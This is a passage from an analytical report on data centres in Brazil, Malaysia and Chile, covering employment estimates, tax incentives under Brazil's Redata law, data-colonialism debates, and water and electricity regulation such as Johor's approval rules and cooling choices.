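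The second step is mathematically flawed because its result depends on the unit used for the spending. FGV raised 3.624, the spending in billions of reais, to the power of 0.4. With the spending in millions of reais, the same formula would reduce it to 27 million reais and produce about 200 jobs. With the spending in billions of dollars, the formula would increase it from 3.6 billion reais to 4.4 billion and produce about 33,000 jobs. Leaving the step out gives about 27,000 jobs.

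In the third step, FGV used software development and information services as a stand-in for data centres, because Brazil's official tables have no data-centre industry. This is a poor match because software firms spend heavily on staff, while a data-centre developer buys concrete, cables and chillers. The model therefore puts 7,731 of the jobs in the information industry and only 150 in building construction. Companies told FGV that an average of about 4,170 people work on such a site during construction, which is probably a better guide than the model's total.

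The 12,560 jobs are also unlikely to all exist at the same time. The ratio of 7.5 comes from annual figures, so each "job" is best read as one year's work. Spread over 18 to 36 months, that work would occupy between 4,200 and 8,400 people at once. The model assumes that these workers and suppliers were otherwise idle, so it doesn't subtract the work they would have done elsewhere.

### How many people work there afterwards

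FGV's estimate of 1,860 permanent jobs comes from its assumption that 15% of the jobs would last, not from the model. It based that assumption on American studies and conversations with companies, and it advises readers to treat the numbers as orders of magnitude. The total consists of 520 people in operations, head office and maintenance, 250 in services such as security and cleaning, and 1,090 in other industries.

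The table compares the figure of 520 staff with other staff counts. Two of the figures come from American research that FGV cites. Syed and colleagues call the African jobs "direct" but do not say how many are permanent.

| Site | Capacity | Jobs | Jobs per MW | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model site in Brazil | 100 MW | 520 | 5.2 | FGV |
| Model site in Florida | 1,000 MW | 547 | 0.5 | Diao and Parker, cited by FGV |
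| Typical American site | Not given | 30–100 | – | Yue and Zeng, cited by FGV |
| Most sites in Malaysia | About 9 MW on average | 30–50 | 3–5 | AMRO |
| Africa Data Centres' expansion | 31 MW | About 100 | 3.2 | Syed and colleagues |

FGV's site employs almost as many people as a Florida site ten times its size. Part of the gap may come from head-office staff, who could work in São Paulo wherever the site is. Every site needs guards and technicians around the clock, so small sites need more people per megawatt. The Malaysian and African ratios therefore probably overstate the staffing of a 100 MW campus.

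Yue and Zeng also found that employment rose by 3.5% and wages by 5% in American counties that gained a data centre. The effect was concentrated in metropolitan areas and could be negligible outside them. This is discouraging for places like Tarluvada, although American counties are not closely comparable.

Scala has since made a much larger claim. In July 2026 the Brazilian telecommunications outlet TeleSíntese reported the company's view that 3.7 trillion reais of investment could lead to 230,000 permanent jobs. Scaling up FGV's result for one site to that amount would give about 275,000 jobs, which is close to Scala's figure. But FGV warns in the same study that applying its ratios to trillions of reais can produce unrealistic results.

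### What stays in the country

Malaysia imports most of the equipment for its data centres, including generators, cooling systems, routers, servers and access controls. AMRO estimates that only about 30% of the value added from capital spending stays in the country, mostly in construction and in the production of cement, steel and glass. Malaysian firms make simple server racks, but large operators want racks with the computers, power and cooling built in. Foreign manufacturers supply nearly all of these, some from factories in Malaysia that employ local assembly workers.

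The 30% figure is roughly double FGV's 14%. The two measure slightly different things, and AI servers are so expensive that a country's share shrinks as a site adds more of them.

Once a site opens, the share of spending that stays in Malaysia rises to about 70% of operating costs, mainly rent and utility bills. Rent paid to a foreign-owned landlord counts towards Malaysia's output, though the profit may leave the country. The example facility pays a Malaysian utility $74 million a year for electricity, and the utility spends part of that on imported coal. Electricity is a large part of what Malaysia earns from data centres, so the country gains most from the activity that puts the most strain on its grid.

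Data centres can also bring in export income when customers abroad pay for computing. A company that serves its own foreign users sets the price its local subsidiary charges, so the recorded exports may be small. The servers count as imports. If the owner of FGV's site replaced $4 billion of equipment every five years, it would import an average of $800 million worth a year, and the site would improve the trade balance only if it earned or saved more than that. But a foreign owner pays for its own servers, so the host country doesn't lose that money.

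### The tax that governments give up

Brazil's Redata law took effect in September 2026. It suspends import duty, the tax on manufactured goods and two federal sales taxes (Senado Federal, *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers*, 2026). The suspension covers equipment bought over five years (Correio do Povo, *Entenda o que muda com a lei que dá incentivos fiscais a data centers*). A factsheet by the Brazilian policy monitor Política por Inteiro puts the cost to the government at 5.2 billion reais in 2026. If that estimate assumes a full year, the actual cost will be much lower, because the law applied for less than four months of 2026.

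The tax relief can cost a lot per job. If the suspended taxes would have added 15% to the price of the 20 billion reais of computing equipment at FGV's site, the relief would be worth 3 billion reais, or 1.6 million reais ($320,000) for each of the 1,860 permanent jobs. FGV estimates that construction adds about 1.5 billion reais to the economy, before counting what workers spend. Brazilian governments collect about a third of national income in tax, so they would recover some 500 million reais.

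Whether the 3 billion is a loss depends on what the company would have done without the relief. Brazil loses the revenue if the company would have built there anyway, but not if it would have built in another country. Servers are the largest cost of an AI site, so a tax on them could plausibly change a company's choice, but only the company knows whether it would. In Malaysia, a full investment allowance can save a company $24 million in tax for each $100 million it spends, while about $30 million of value added stays in the country.

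### The argument that this is colonialism

Some critics say these unequal returns follow an old pattern. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that colonial powers once seized land and labour, and that companies now take data from people's daily lives as if it were a free raw material. They call this "data colonialism" and think it happens in rich countries too. On their account, it would continue wherever companies put the servers.

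In a 2025 interview with the climate news outlet Drilled, Karen Hao said that AI companies are building empires that depend on extracting labour, energy, minerals, land and water. Hao objects to the scale of these companies' models and argues that small systems built for one task would bring clearer benefits while using far fewer resources. Large models have become much more capable since then, which weakens the claim that their benefits are unclear, but it is still an open question who receives those benefits.

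Sebastián Lehuedé, who studies the ethics of AI at King's College London, argues that the imbalance of power between companies and residents goes beyond a lack of transparency. In *Data Centre Activism in Chile & Beyond*, slides presented through UNCTAD, Lehuedé argues that innovation happens mainly in the Global North and that communities have no viable alternative to the technology on offer. Publishing water figures would therefore not be enough. According to one slide, Google's Cerrillos site would use as much water in a day as the whole district does in a year. This appears to repeat the thousandfold error in the utility's figures, but Lehuedé's argument about power doesn't depend on it.

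Latin American scholars use "extractivism" for removing natural resources in large volumes, mostly to export them with little processing. The most careful attempt to apply this idea to data centres is *Los centros de datos como centros de conflictos* (García Domínguez, 2025), which argues that they take in water and electricity and turn them into data for people in other parts of the world. García Domínguez concedes that the fit is imperfect, because no water leaves the country and rain replenishes it, unlike ore. The harm is that some people lose access to the water in the meantime.

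García Domínguez uses the term "ecological coloniality" for rich countries' ability to protect their own environments by using up those of poorer ones, while paying too little for it. The shift of data centres from Singapore to Johor partly fits this description. Singapore stopped approving large sites, and companies built in Johor, where coal and gas plants supply them. This spared Singapore's environment at Johor's expense, although Singapore is not a typical colonial power. Worldwide, however, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America together receive less than 4% of new data-centre capacity, according to IEA figures that Syed and colleagues cite. That share should be much higher if rich countries were moving the burden south on a large scale.

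### The argument that the South has too few

Supporters of data centres cite this same small share. Syed and colleagues put Africa's portion of world capacity at under 2%. CEBRI's *Data centers no Brasil*, a factsheet by a Brazilian foreign-policy institute, counted 297 data centres in the Netherlands in 2024 and 163 in Brazil, which has about twelve times as many people. Supporters see the injustice as exclusion, because countries without their own capacity pay foreign companies for computing and depend on foreign governments not to cut it off.

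Dos Santos Filho argues that a data centre should get credit for the work it makes possible in banks, hospitals, universities and software companies, not only for the staff inside the building. Some of its staff can also work remotely from other states. Domestic computing capacity can make it easier to keep sensitive data in Brazil, although the country's data law doesn't generally require that.

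Host governments have accepted much of this case. BNDES, Brazil's state development bank, works from the hypothesis that AI data centres will become central to industry this century, and Brazil and Chile have drawn up national policies to attract them. Brazil had a $6.8 billion deficit in computing and information services in 2024, which Brasscom, the Brazilian technology industry association, blames on the higher cost of processing data there. The deficit includes software, so new data centres could reduce only part of it.

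Speed is a better argument for nearby data centres for some uses than for others. A signal from São Paulo to Virginia and back takes at least 75 milliseconds. That delay slows a payment system that needs many round trips, but it is hardly noticeable when a chatbot takes several seconds to answer.

The comparison with the Netherlands is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dutch data centres serve much of Europe. Some places also need internet connections more than data centres. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2025* (2025) finds that sub-Saharan Africa attracts only about 5% of the $14 billion a year it needs to close its gap in internet connections. A village without a connection gains nothing from a data centre in the capital. Ten countries accounted for nearly 80% of the money that foreign investors committed to digital projects in developing countries between 2020 and 2024, and UNCTAD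 stresses that the benefits are not automatic.

### Who uses it, who owns it and who pays

Parts of the extraction argument are factual, and whether they hold differs from site to site. The Pecém data centre will serve TikTok users outside Brazil, which fits the argument well. Brazil's Redata tax scheme requires companies to reserve some capacity for the domestic market, but joining is optional, and Pecém is in an export-processing zone with its own tax exemptions. By contrast, payment companies' servers in Mumbai serve Indians, as Indian rules require.

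Control over data depends more on who owns a data centre than on where it is. A 2018 American law lets the authorities, with a court order, demand data that American companies control anywhere in the world. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63% of the market, according to figures that Lehuedé cites, so many data centres in the Global South come under that law. Local owners still need imported chips, as the paused loan for the Pecém site showed.

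Other grid users may end up sharing the cost of new power lines for data centres. Machado da Costa (2026) reports in *Redata encontra fila de mais de 56 GW por energia para data centers* that developers have requested more than 56 GW of connections for data centres in Brazil, and that São Paulo alone needs 1.6 billion reais of new transmission lines. Developers could afford those lines, which would cost about 6% as much as one 100 MW AI site. But Brazil generally recovers the cost of shared lines from everyone who uses the grid, and developers pay directly only for their own connections.

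Brazil also asks for a financial guarantee with each connection request, which protects other customers if the developer never builds. FGV recommends easing such guarantees because they could make projects unviable. Easing them would help the study's sponsor and leave other customers with more of the risk. By contrast, more than 40 cities, including Mumbai, Nairobi and Rio de Janeiro, signed a pact in July 2026 that calls on developers to pay directly for infrastructure upgrades (Clements, 2026, *Engines of progress or machines of exploitation?*).

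### Where facts run out

People who agree on the facts about Pecém could still disagree about whether Brazil should sell its water and electricity through data centres, as it already does through soya and iron ore. They might all accept that foreign users watch the videos, ByteDance keeps most of the profit, Brazilian builders get a few years of work, and the nearest wells fall by 20 centimetres.

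Dos Santos Filho and Clements could also disagree about how to add up gains and losses. Dos Santos Filho asks under what conditions the social benefits exceed the costs. That test can approve a project even if the people who lose are never compensated. Clements wants the people who bear the burdens to share in the benefits, which is a stricter standard.

A government's invitation doesn't establish the consent of the Anacé, who say that nobody asked them. If a people has a right to consultation, it keeps that right even when a study finds little effect on its wells. Better data on the aquifer would show how the project might affect the Anacé, but it wouldn't end the dispute.

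### Must countries choose between AI, the environment and affordable resources?

Syed and colleagues propose that no country can simultaneously maximise control over its own AI, minimise its environmental impact, and keep water, power and land affordable for its citizens. They call this a trilemma and support it with four cases. The United Arab Emirates has control but suffers heavy environmental damage, and Bangladesh wants control but lacks the infrastructure. India has partial control and a growing burden, while Kenya has little computing capacity and has suffered little damage.

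The failure of four countries to meet all three goals doesn't prove that no country can. A trilemma needs a mechanism that makes the third goal impossible once a country has the other two. The paper cites physical limits on water and energy, and describes the conflict as "not a temporary engineering problem awaiting a technical fix". But in its own results, immersion cooling cuts the Emirati cluster's water use by 98%, which loosens the water limit.

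The paper never measures affordability, the third goal. It gives no water prices or electricity bills and no estimate of how either would change. Its modelled cluster is also too small to affect either. About 11 million people live in the Emirates and use more than 500 litres each a day, or some 2,000 billion litres a year in total. The cluster's 34.3 million litres would add less than 0.002%. At the model's rates, the planned 5 GW Stargate campus would add about 6.5% with evaporative cooling, but only 0.1% with immersion cooling.

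Syed and colleagues don't measure control over AI either. They say that the Emirates "maximizes" it, yet American companies back the Stargate campus and the chips come from Nvidia. Kenya comes close to meeting the environmental goal but lacks computing capacity. A shortage of money may explain this more than any conflict between the goals.

The result also depends on how much computing a country needs for control. The paper calculates that training a very large model on 25,000 GPUs for 90 days uses about 69,000 MWh, while adapting an existing model on eight GPUs for a week uses 1.7 MWh. If adapting a model is enough, the environmental conflict nearly disappears. But a country that adapts someone else's model still depends on its developer, so it would have less control by the paper's own definition.

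The word "maximise" makes the claim easy to defend, because any two goals that draw on the same budget or river will conflict at the extreme. It is more useful to ask whether a country can have enough of all three, which depends partly on the size of the project. In Bangladesh, where power rationing is common, the modelled cluster would draw 2.35 MW, about 0.014% of a peak demand of roughly 17,000 MW. The 100 MW example facility could draw 140 MW, or 0.8%, which could noticeably lengthen the power cuts.

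## Rules and engineering that reduce the damage

Governments can reduce the damage from data centres by attaching conditions to tax relief, refusing wasteful designs or limiting a site's water supply. Operators can choose cooling systems that evaporate little water and replace some diesel with batteries. Most of the rules date from 2025 or 2026, so there are almost no measured results yet.

### Brazil's Redata law

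President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed the Redata law on 15 September 2026. BMA's *Redata* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the final text, lists what a company must do in return for the tax relief:

- offer at least 10% of its computing to the Brazilian market
- use no more than 0.05 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, measured once a year
- cover all its electricity with supply contracts or its own plants, using "renewable or low-emission" sources
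- spend 2% of the value of the tax-free equipment on research in Brazil
- meet sustainability indicators that the government has yet to define

According to Felsberg Advogados, another law firm, the 2025 decree on which the law is based required companies that broke their commitments to repay the suspended taxes with interest and penalties.

Joining Redata is voluntary, so the water limit binds only companies that want the tax relief. The benefits are strongest in 2026, according to Machado Meyer's *PL 278/26 seeks to reinstitute Redata*, because a wider tax reform abolishes several of the suspended taxes after that year. The government expects to give up 5.2 billion reais in tax revenue in 2026 but only 1 billion in each of the next two years, Senado Federal reports. Companies could not easily use the 2026 benefits, because the government still had not published the detailed rules in late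 November.

Companies that serve only foreign users have even less reason to join. They can replace the 10% domestic share with extra research spending worth 10% of the equipment's value. Added to the standard 2%, this brings the total to 12%, so such a company gains only if the suspended taxes would have cost it more than that.

The delay comes from a dispute between ministries over energy sources, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Discussão sobre gás natural atrasa benefícios fiscais para data centers* (2026). The lower house had required "clean or renewable" electricity, which excluded fossil fuels. The Senate changed this to "renewable or low-emission" and deleted a definition of "low-emission", which could allow natural gas. The next day, the energy minister argued for including gas.

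*Data center incentives become law, but disputes around them remain* (Ribeiro, 2026) reports that the Finance Ministry wanted new data centres in the north-east to absorb curtailed wind and solar power. The law gives them only a small reason to go there, cutting the research and domestic-market commitments by a fifth in the North, Northeast and Centre-West. For the AI site in the FGV study, which has 20 billion reais of equipment, the research commitment would fall from 400 million to 320 million reais, a saving of about 0.3% of the site's cost.

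Officials disagree about whether data centres will raise electricity bills, according to *While Americans turn against data centers, Brazil offers tax breaks* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Redata's conditions don't address that question.

### What a limit per kilowatt-hour leaves out

The limit of 0.05 litres is strict, and no site that relies on cooling towers all year could meet it. Dos Santos Filho cites 2025 global averages of 0.12 litres at Amazon's cloud business and 0.27 at Microsoft. But a ratio leaves out things that matter to the people who share the water.

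The rule does not cap total water use. A 1 GW campus running constantly could use 1.2 million litres a day and still comply, and the allowance grows with every server the operator adds.

The ratio also doesn't reflect seasonal differences in water use, because the law averages it over a year. Evaporating all the heat takes about 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour at a PUE of 1.2, so the example facility could do that for ten days a year and use no water on the other days. It would use about 3 million litres on each of those ten days, which would probably fall in the hottest and driest weeks.

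Under the limit, a litre of treated sewage counts the same as a litre from a village aquifer, so the Pecém data centre could comply easily and still affect its neighbours' wells.

A permit could cover all three by capping the litres a site may take from each source per day and per month. The conditions BMA lists include no such cap. They also set no limit on PUE, so a company could meet the water limit with an inefficient dry system, unless the government adds a PUE limit to its sustainability indicators. Mayer Brown (2025) noted that the earlier decree left the method of measuring and verifying water use to later regulation. Critics quoted in MLex's *Brazil approves data center bill with tax incentives for foreign firms* (2026) call the environmental safeguards vague and worry about the territories of Indigenous and other traditional communities.

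### Johor's approval rules

In Johor, a state technical committee reviews data centre projects before construction starts. It considers each project's expected water and power demand, the limits of the local utilities, the development zone and the water usage effectiveness (WUE), according to the trade publication BTW Media. Developers must also state where their electricity will come from, and renewable power counts in their favour.

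In November 2025 Johor told developers planning water-intensive cooling that they would have to wait until 2027 for approval of their water supply. w.media's *Stressing over Johor’s ‘water stress’* (2025), an opinion piece in a trade outlet, explains that the delay covers only sites that would run evaporative cooling around the clock on mains water. Days later an official, Mohd Jafni Md Shukor, told the state assembly that Johor would also stop approving "Tier 1 and Tier 2" data centres. He argued that these can use 50 million litres of water a day, up to 200 times as much as higher-tier sites, according to The Star's *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries*.

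The tiers, however, grade reliability. The Uptime Institute, which created the best-known scale, bases them on how well a site keeps running when equipment fails or needs maintenance:

| Tier | What the site can withstand |
|---|---|
| I | No spare equipment, so maintenance and most faults stop the servers |
| II | Some spare pumps, chillers and generators, but a single path for power and cooling |
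| III | Staff can take any part out of service without stopping the servers |
| IV | Any single fault leaves the servers running |

A Tier IV site with cooling towers evaporates about as much water as a Tier I site with the same towers and load. Read literally, Johor's rule would reject a small, basic site with dry coolers and allow a huge Tier III campus with towers. It would also exclude few large projects, because cloud companies generally want Tier III reliability anyway.

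The figure of 50 million litres a day also cannot be for one basic data centre. Cooling towers that drain their water when it is four times as salty as the supply take in about 2.4 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 50 million litres a day would cool about 870 MW of computing, which was Johor's entire live capacity in 2025. w.media suggests that the sites with evaporative cooling are mostly in the two lower tiers, but it also quotes James Rix of the property consultancy JLL, who estimates that about 60% of Malaysia's data centres use evaporative cooling. Most of those are unlikely to be basic sites.

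Johor's WUE threshold addresses water directly but is loose. WUE must be below 1.8, which is 36 times Brazil's limit and about what a site uses when it removes all its heat by evaporating water. The threshold would be somewhat stricter if Johor counts water withdrawn rather than consumed, because a site with cooling towers would then have to release part of its heat another way.

If every project in the 7 GW that JLL counts as operating, under construction or planned ran at 70% of capacity and used 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, together they would use about 210 million litres a day. That is two-thirds of the spare capacity of Johor's treatment works, which can produce 2,352 million litres a day and averaged 2,037 million in 2025. It is also as much as the two treatment plants that Johor is building can supply. w.media gives a much larger figure of 675 million cubic metres for 5 GW,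 but its own estimate of 4.16 million litres a day for 100 MW works out to about 76 million cubic metres a year.

### Limiting and pricing the water supply

Utilities can also supply less water than a developer requests. Malaysia's energy minister told parliament that data centres in Johor and Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur, had received less than a third of the water they first requested. This limit costs the state little and needs no inspectors, because the utility already controls and meters the supply. How much water it saves is less clear, since operators often request more than they need. Parliament also heard that some data centres were buying water and bringing it in by tanker, which moves the demand to another source.

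Johor has charged industrial and other high-volume users more for water since August 2025. The higher price helps pay for new treatment works but is unlikely to change how a site cools its servers. Evaporative cooling saves the example facility about $6.1 million in electricity a year and uses 800 million litres of water. Switching to dry cooling would therefore save the operator money only if water cost more than $7.60 per 1,000 litres, several times what industrial customers usually pay.

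### Reclaimed water

Treated sewage can replace drinking water in cooling towers after extra filtering. Within ten months, Bridge Data Centres built a plant in Johor that processes 5 million litres of effluent a day, and it may expand the plant to 20 million. Malaysia's sewage company and a state partner supply 12 million litres a day from 13 treatment works. If the two volumes do not overlap, they could supply the cooling towers for about 300 MW of computing, roughly a third of Johor's operating capacity in 2025.

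Reverse osmosis, which pushes water through a fine membrane, uses roughly 1 kWh per 1,000 litres. Treating the example facility's annual supply would therefore use about 0.1% of its electricity. The main costs are the plant and the pipes from the sewage works.

In wet Johor, much of the wastewater would otherwise flow down rivers to the sea, so reusing it harms few people. In a dry region, the regulator must first find out whether farmers, wetlands or factories already depend on the wastewater, as factories do in Chennai. Reclaimed water is therefore a better remedy in Johor than in Querétaro, even though scarcity makes it more attractive in Querétaro.

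### Dry cooling in hot, humid places

Dry cooling removes the need for water at the site but uses more electricity. Google says water cooling reduces a data centre's energy use by about 10% in many places. In Malaysia, the example facility would use an extra 61 million kWh a year with dry cooling, which would emit about 40,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, an increase of roughly 8%.

Humidity makes cooling harder but reduces the advantage of evaporative cooling towers over dry coolers. A tower can cool water only to a few degrees above the wet-bulb temperature, which is the temperature of a wet surface in moving air. On a typical hot afternoon in Johor, the air is about 32°C and the wet-bulb temperature about 26°C, so a tower would supply water at roughly 30°C and a dry cooler at 37°C. In Riyadh, summer afternoons reach 43°C but the wet-bulb temperature is near 21°C, so a tower would supply water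 at about 25°C and a dry cooler at 48°C. Giving up evaporation therefore makes the cooling water about 7°C warmer in Johor and 23°C warmer in Riyadh, where water is also scarcer.

Johor has no cool season when data centres could switch off their chillers, so the energy penalty lasts all year. AI racks that accept coolant at 45°C would remove most of it.

### Choosing sites by water stress

Dry cooling can also move water use to power stations in drier places. Talukder, Bin Rahim and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Bits and Drops*, measured this for the United States by giving each county a stress factor for each month. The factor is the average amount of water left over in the country, after people and ecosystems have taken what they need, divided by the amount left over in that county. It runs from 0.1 to 100. They then calculated:

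Stress-adjusted water = *w* × *s* + *v* × *p*

Here *w* is the water consumed on site, *s* is the stress factor there, *v* is the water consumed at power stations, and *p* is the average stress factor at their locations.

Suppose dry cooling saves 1.8 litres of water on site for each kilowatt-hour of computing but raises the PUE from 1.2 to 1.5. If power stations consume 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, the extra 0.3 kilowatt-hours of electricity uses 0.54 litres. Dry cooling then reduces the stress-adjusted total unless the water-stress weight at the power stations, *p*, is more than 3.3 times the weight at the data centre, *s*. If the PUE rose only to 1.3, *p* would have to be more than ten times *s*. Talukder and colleagues recommend dry cooling at a PUE of up to about 1.5 and advise caution from 1.8, where carbon emissions also rise steeply.

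Researchers have simulated moving computing work between American cities and times of day. The best schedule cut stress-adjusted water use by up to 25%, but the simulation assumed perfect knowledge of future conditions. Schedules that minimised litres alone sometimes increased the stress-adjusted total, because they sent work to places that needed little cooling but relied on power stations that used a lot of water in water-stressed areas.

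In the wetter American markets, rainwater could supply up to all of the cooling water for a 10 MW site. In Johor, which gets roughly 2,400 millimetres of rain a year, the 100 MW example facility would need about 33 hectares of roofs and paving to collect its cooling water, and tanks large enough to lose none of it.

A planning office can use a water-stress map as an easy first check, but the map covers rivers and aquifers, not treatment plants and pipes. Johor would appear low-risk on it, although the state had to delay projects because its plants and pipes could not keep up with demand.

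### Peak hours and backup batteries

A country needs fewer power stations if its data centres can slow down when the grid is short of power. Training AI models can be delayed a few hours more easily than payments or chatbots. If the example facility cut a quarter of its computing at peak hours, it would draw 35 MW less at a PUE of 1.4. With a 30% reserve margin, the country could do without about 45 MW of power stations, worth at least $45 million. Idling a quarter of $3 billion of servers for 100 hours a year would waste about $1.7 million of their value each year. The country gains more than the operator loses, but the operator has no reason to agree unless the tariff rewards it.

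A 2025 Texas law requires large new customers to be able to cut their electricity use in a grid emergency. Eskom, South Africa's state utility, already has arrangements for large industrial customers to cut their use by a set percentage during shortages. Utilities can check compliance from meter readings.

Batteries can replace diesel in short power cuts. Covering a four-hour cut at the example facility's average load would take about 390 MWh of batteries, which would cost around $60 million at $150 per kilowatt-hour. With 300 such cuts a year, as in South Africa in 2023, the batteries would save 32 million litres of diesel a year. If diesel costs a dollar a litre and recharging costs $13 million a year, the batteries would pay for themselves in just over three years. South Africa's cuts largely stopped in 2024, so an operator who bought batteries in 2023 would have saved much less than expected.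 Recharging also adds demand to a grid that is already short of power.

On a reliable grid, generators run for only about 20 hours a year, so batteries save little fuel. Covering a whole day without power would take about $350 million of batteries, which is too expensive. Operators will probably keep some diesel generators, so regulators should limit the hours they run and require filters at sites that use them often.

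### How companies count replenished water

Technology companies also fund projects that return or save water, such as repairing leaks and restoring wetlands. The usual method compares how much water is available with the project to an estimate of how much would be available without it. If several organisations pay for a project, they normally divide the credit.

Google replenished 7.7 billion gallons of water in 2025, or 78% of the roughly 9.9 billion gallons of fresh water it consumed. Its goal is to replenish 120% by 2030, on average across its offices and data centres (Brandt 2026, *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*). A company could meet this average by replenishing 240% of its use in one basin and nothing in another where it uses the same amount of water, even if no river or pipe connects the two. Even within a basin, water added in the wet season may not help a well in the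 dry season.

The goal also allows consumption to grow. Google expects its current projects to replenish more than 19 billion gallons a year by 2030, which would meet the 120% target even if the company consumed nearly 16 billion gallons, about 60% more than in 2025. Google has 165 projects in 97 watersheds, but the new initiatives it listed in November 2026 are all in the United States, across 14 states. Some of them, such as clearing a stream for trout, may help wildlife without adding any water.

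Google's cooling policy does more to protect local water sources. The company commits to air cooling or recycled water where a source is at high risk. But Google decides which sources are at high risk, and in Cerrillos and Canelones it chose air cooling only after residents objected. A regulator could make the same commitment a condition of a permit.

### Tariffs, reporting and combined assessment

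Separate electricity tariffs for large users protect other customers' bills, but they reduce water use and emissions only where higher prices deter a project. Malaysia's 2025 tariff has not visibly deterred projects. Running such a tariff takes little extra work because utilities already meter each large customer, but designing it well takes skilled staff.

Compulsory reporting is a small burden on operators, because they already measure their electricity and water use. Since 2024 the European Union has required data centres with at least 500 kW of IT load to report both each year. Published figures can be used to check press estimates, as Google's voluntary figures can for Quilicura. For a community with wells, the useful figures are monthly withdrawals by source, the highest daily use and the hours generators ran, none of which are included in an annual company total.

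An assessment of combined effects adds up the demand from all the projects that share an aquifer, treatment plant or power line. The permitting agency first needs to know how much the shared source can supply, which may take a year of pumping tests. It can then keep a running total and refuse new permits when the total reaches the limit, so one study can serve many applications.

Malaysia's investment authority must approve every new or expanded data centre, but in August 2025 Baker McKenzie (2025) found no written guidelines for applicants. A national green-building rating that covers energy efficiency (PUE), water efficiency (WUE) and renewable energy has applied to newly registered data-centre projects since February 2026.

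### What a small regulator can enforce

| Measure | What officials must check | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Redata's water limit | Yearly water and computing electricity at each member site | None; detailed rules unpublished in late November 2026 |
| Limited mains supply, Johor and Selangor | One meter per site | Less than a third of requested water allocated |
| Johor's approval committee | Each application, before construction | Nearly 30% refused over about five months in 2024 |
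| Air cooling in place of towers, Chile and Uruguay | Building plans and one visit | Google redesigned both projects |
| Higher tariffs, Malaysia | Bills | No clear fall in the number of projects |
| Replenishment pledges | The company's estimates for each project | 78% of Google's consumption in 2025, but not basin by basin |

The measures that have changed projects are the ones officials can apply once, before a site opens. An inspector can see whether a building has cooling towers, and a utility can refuse a larger connection. To enforce Redata's ratio, officials would have to audit two sets of meters every year, and a company could dispute both sets of readings. In Johor, a ban on evaporative cooling with drinking water would be easier to enforce than the ban on tiers and would save more water.

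Johor's allocations show how much less water operators received than they requested, and Google's redesigns show what it plans to build. None of these results measures whether a river or well holds more water. An agency that limits mains supply also has to license wells and tankers, or developers will get their water from those instead.
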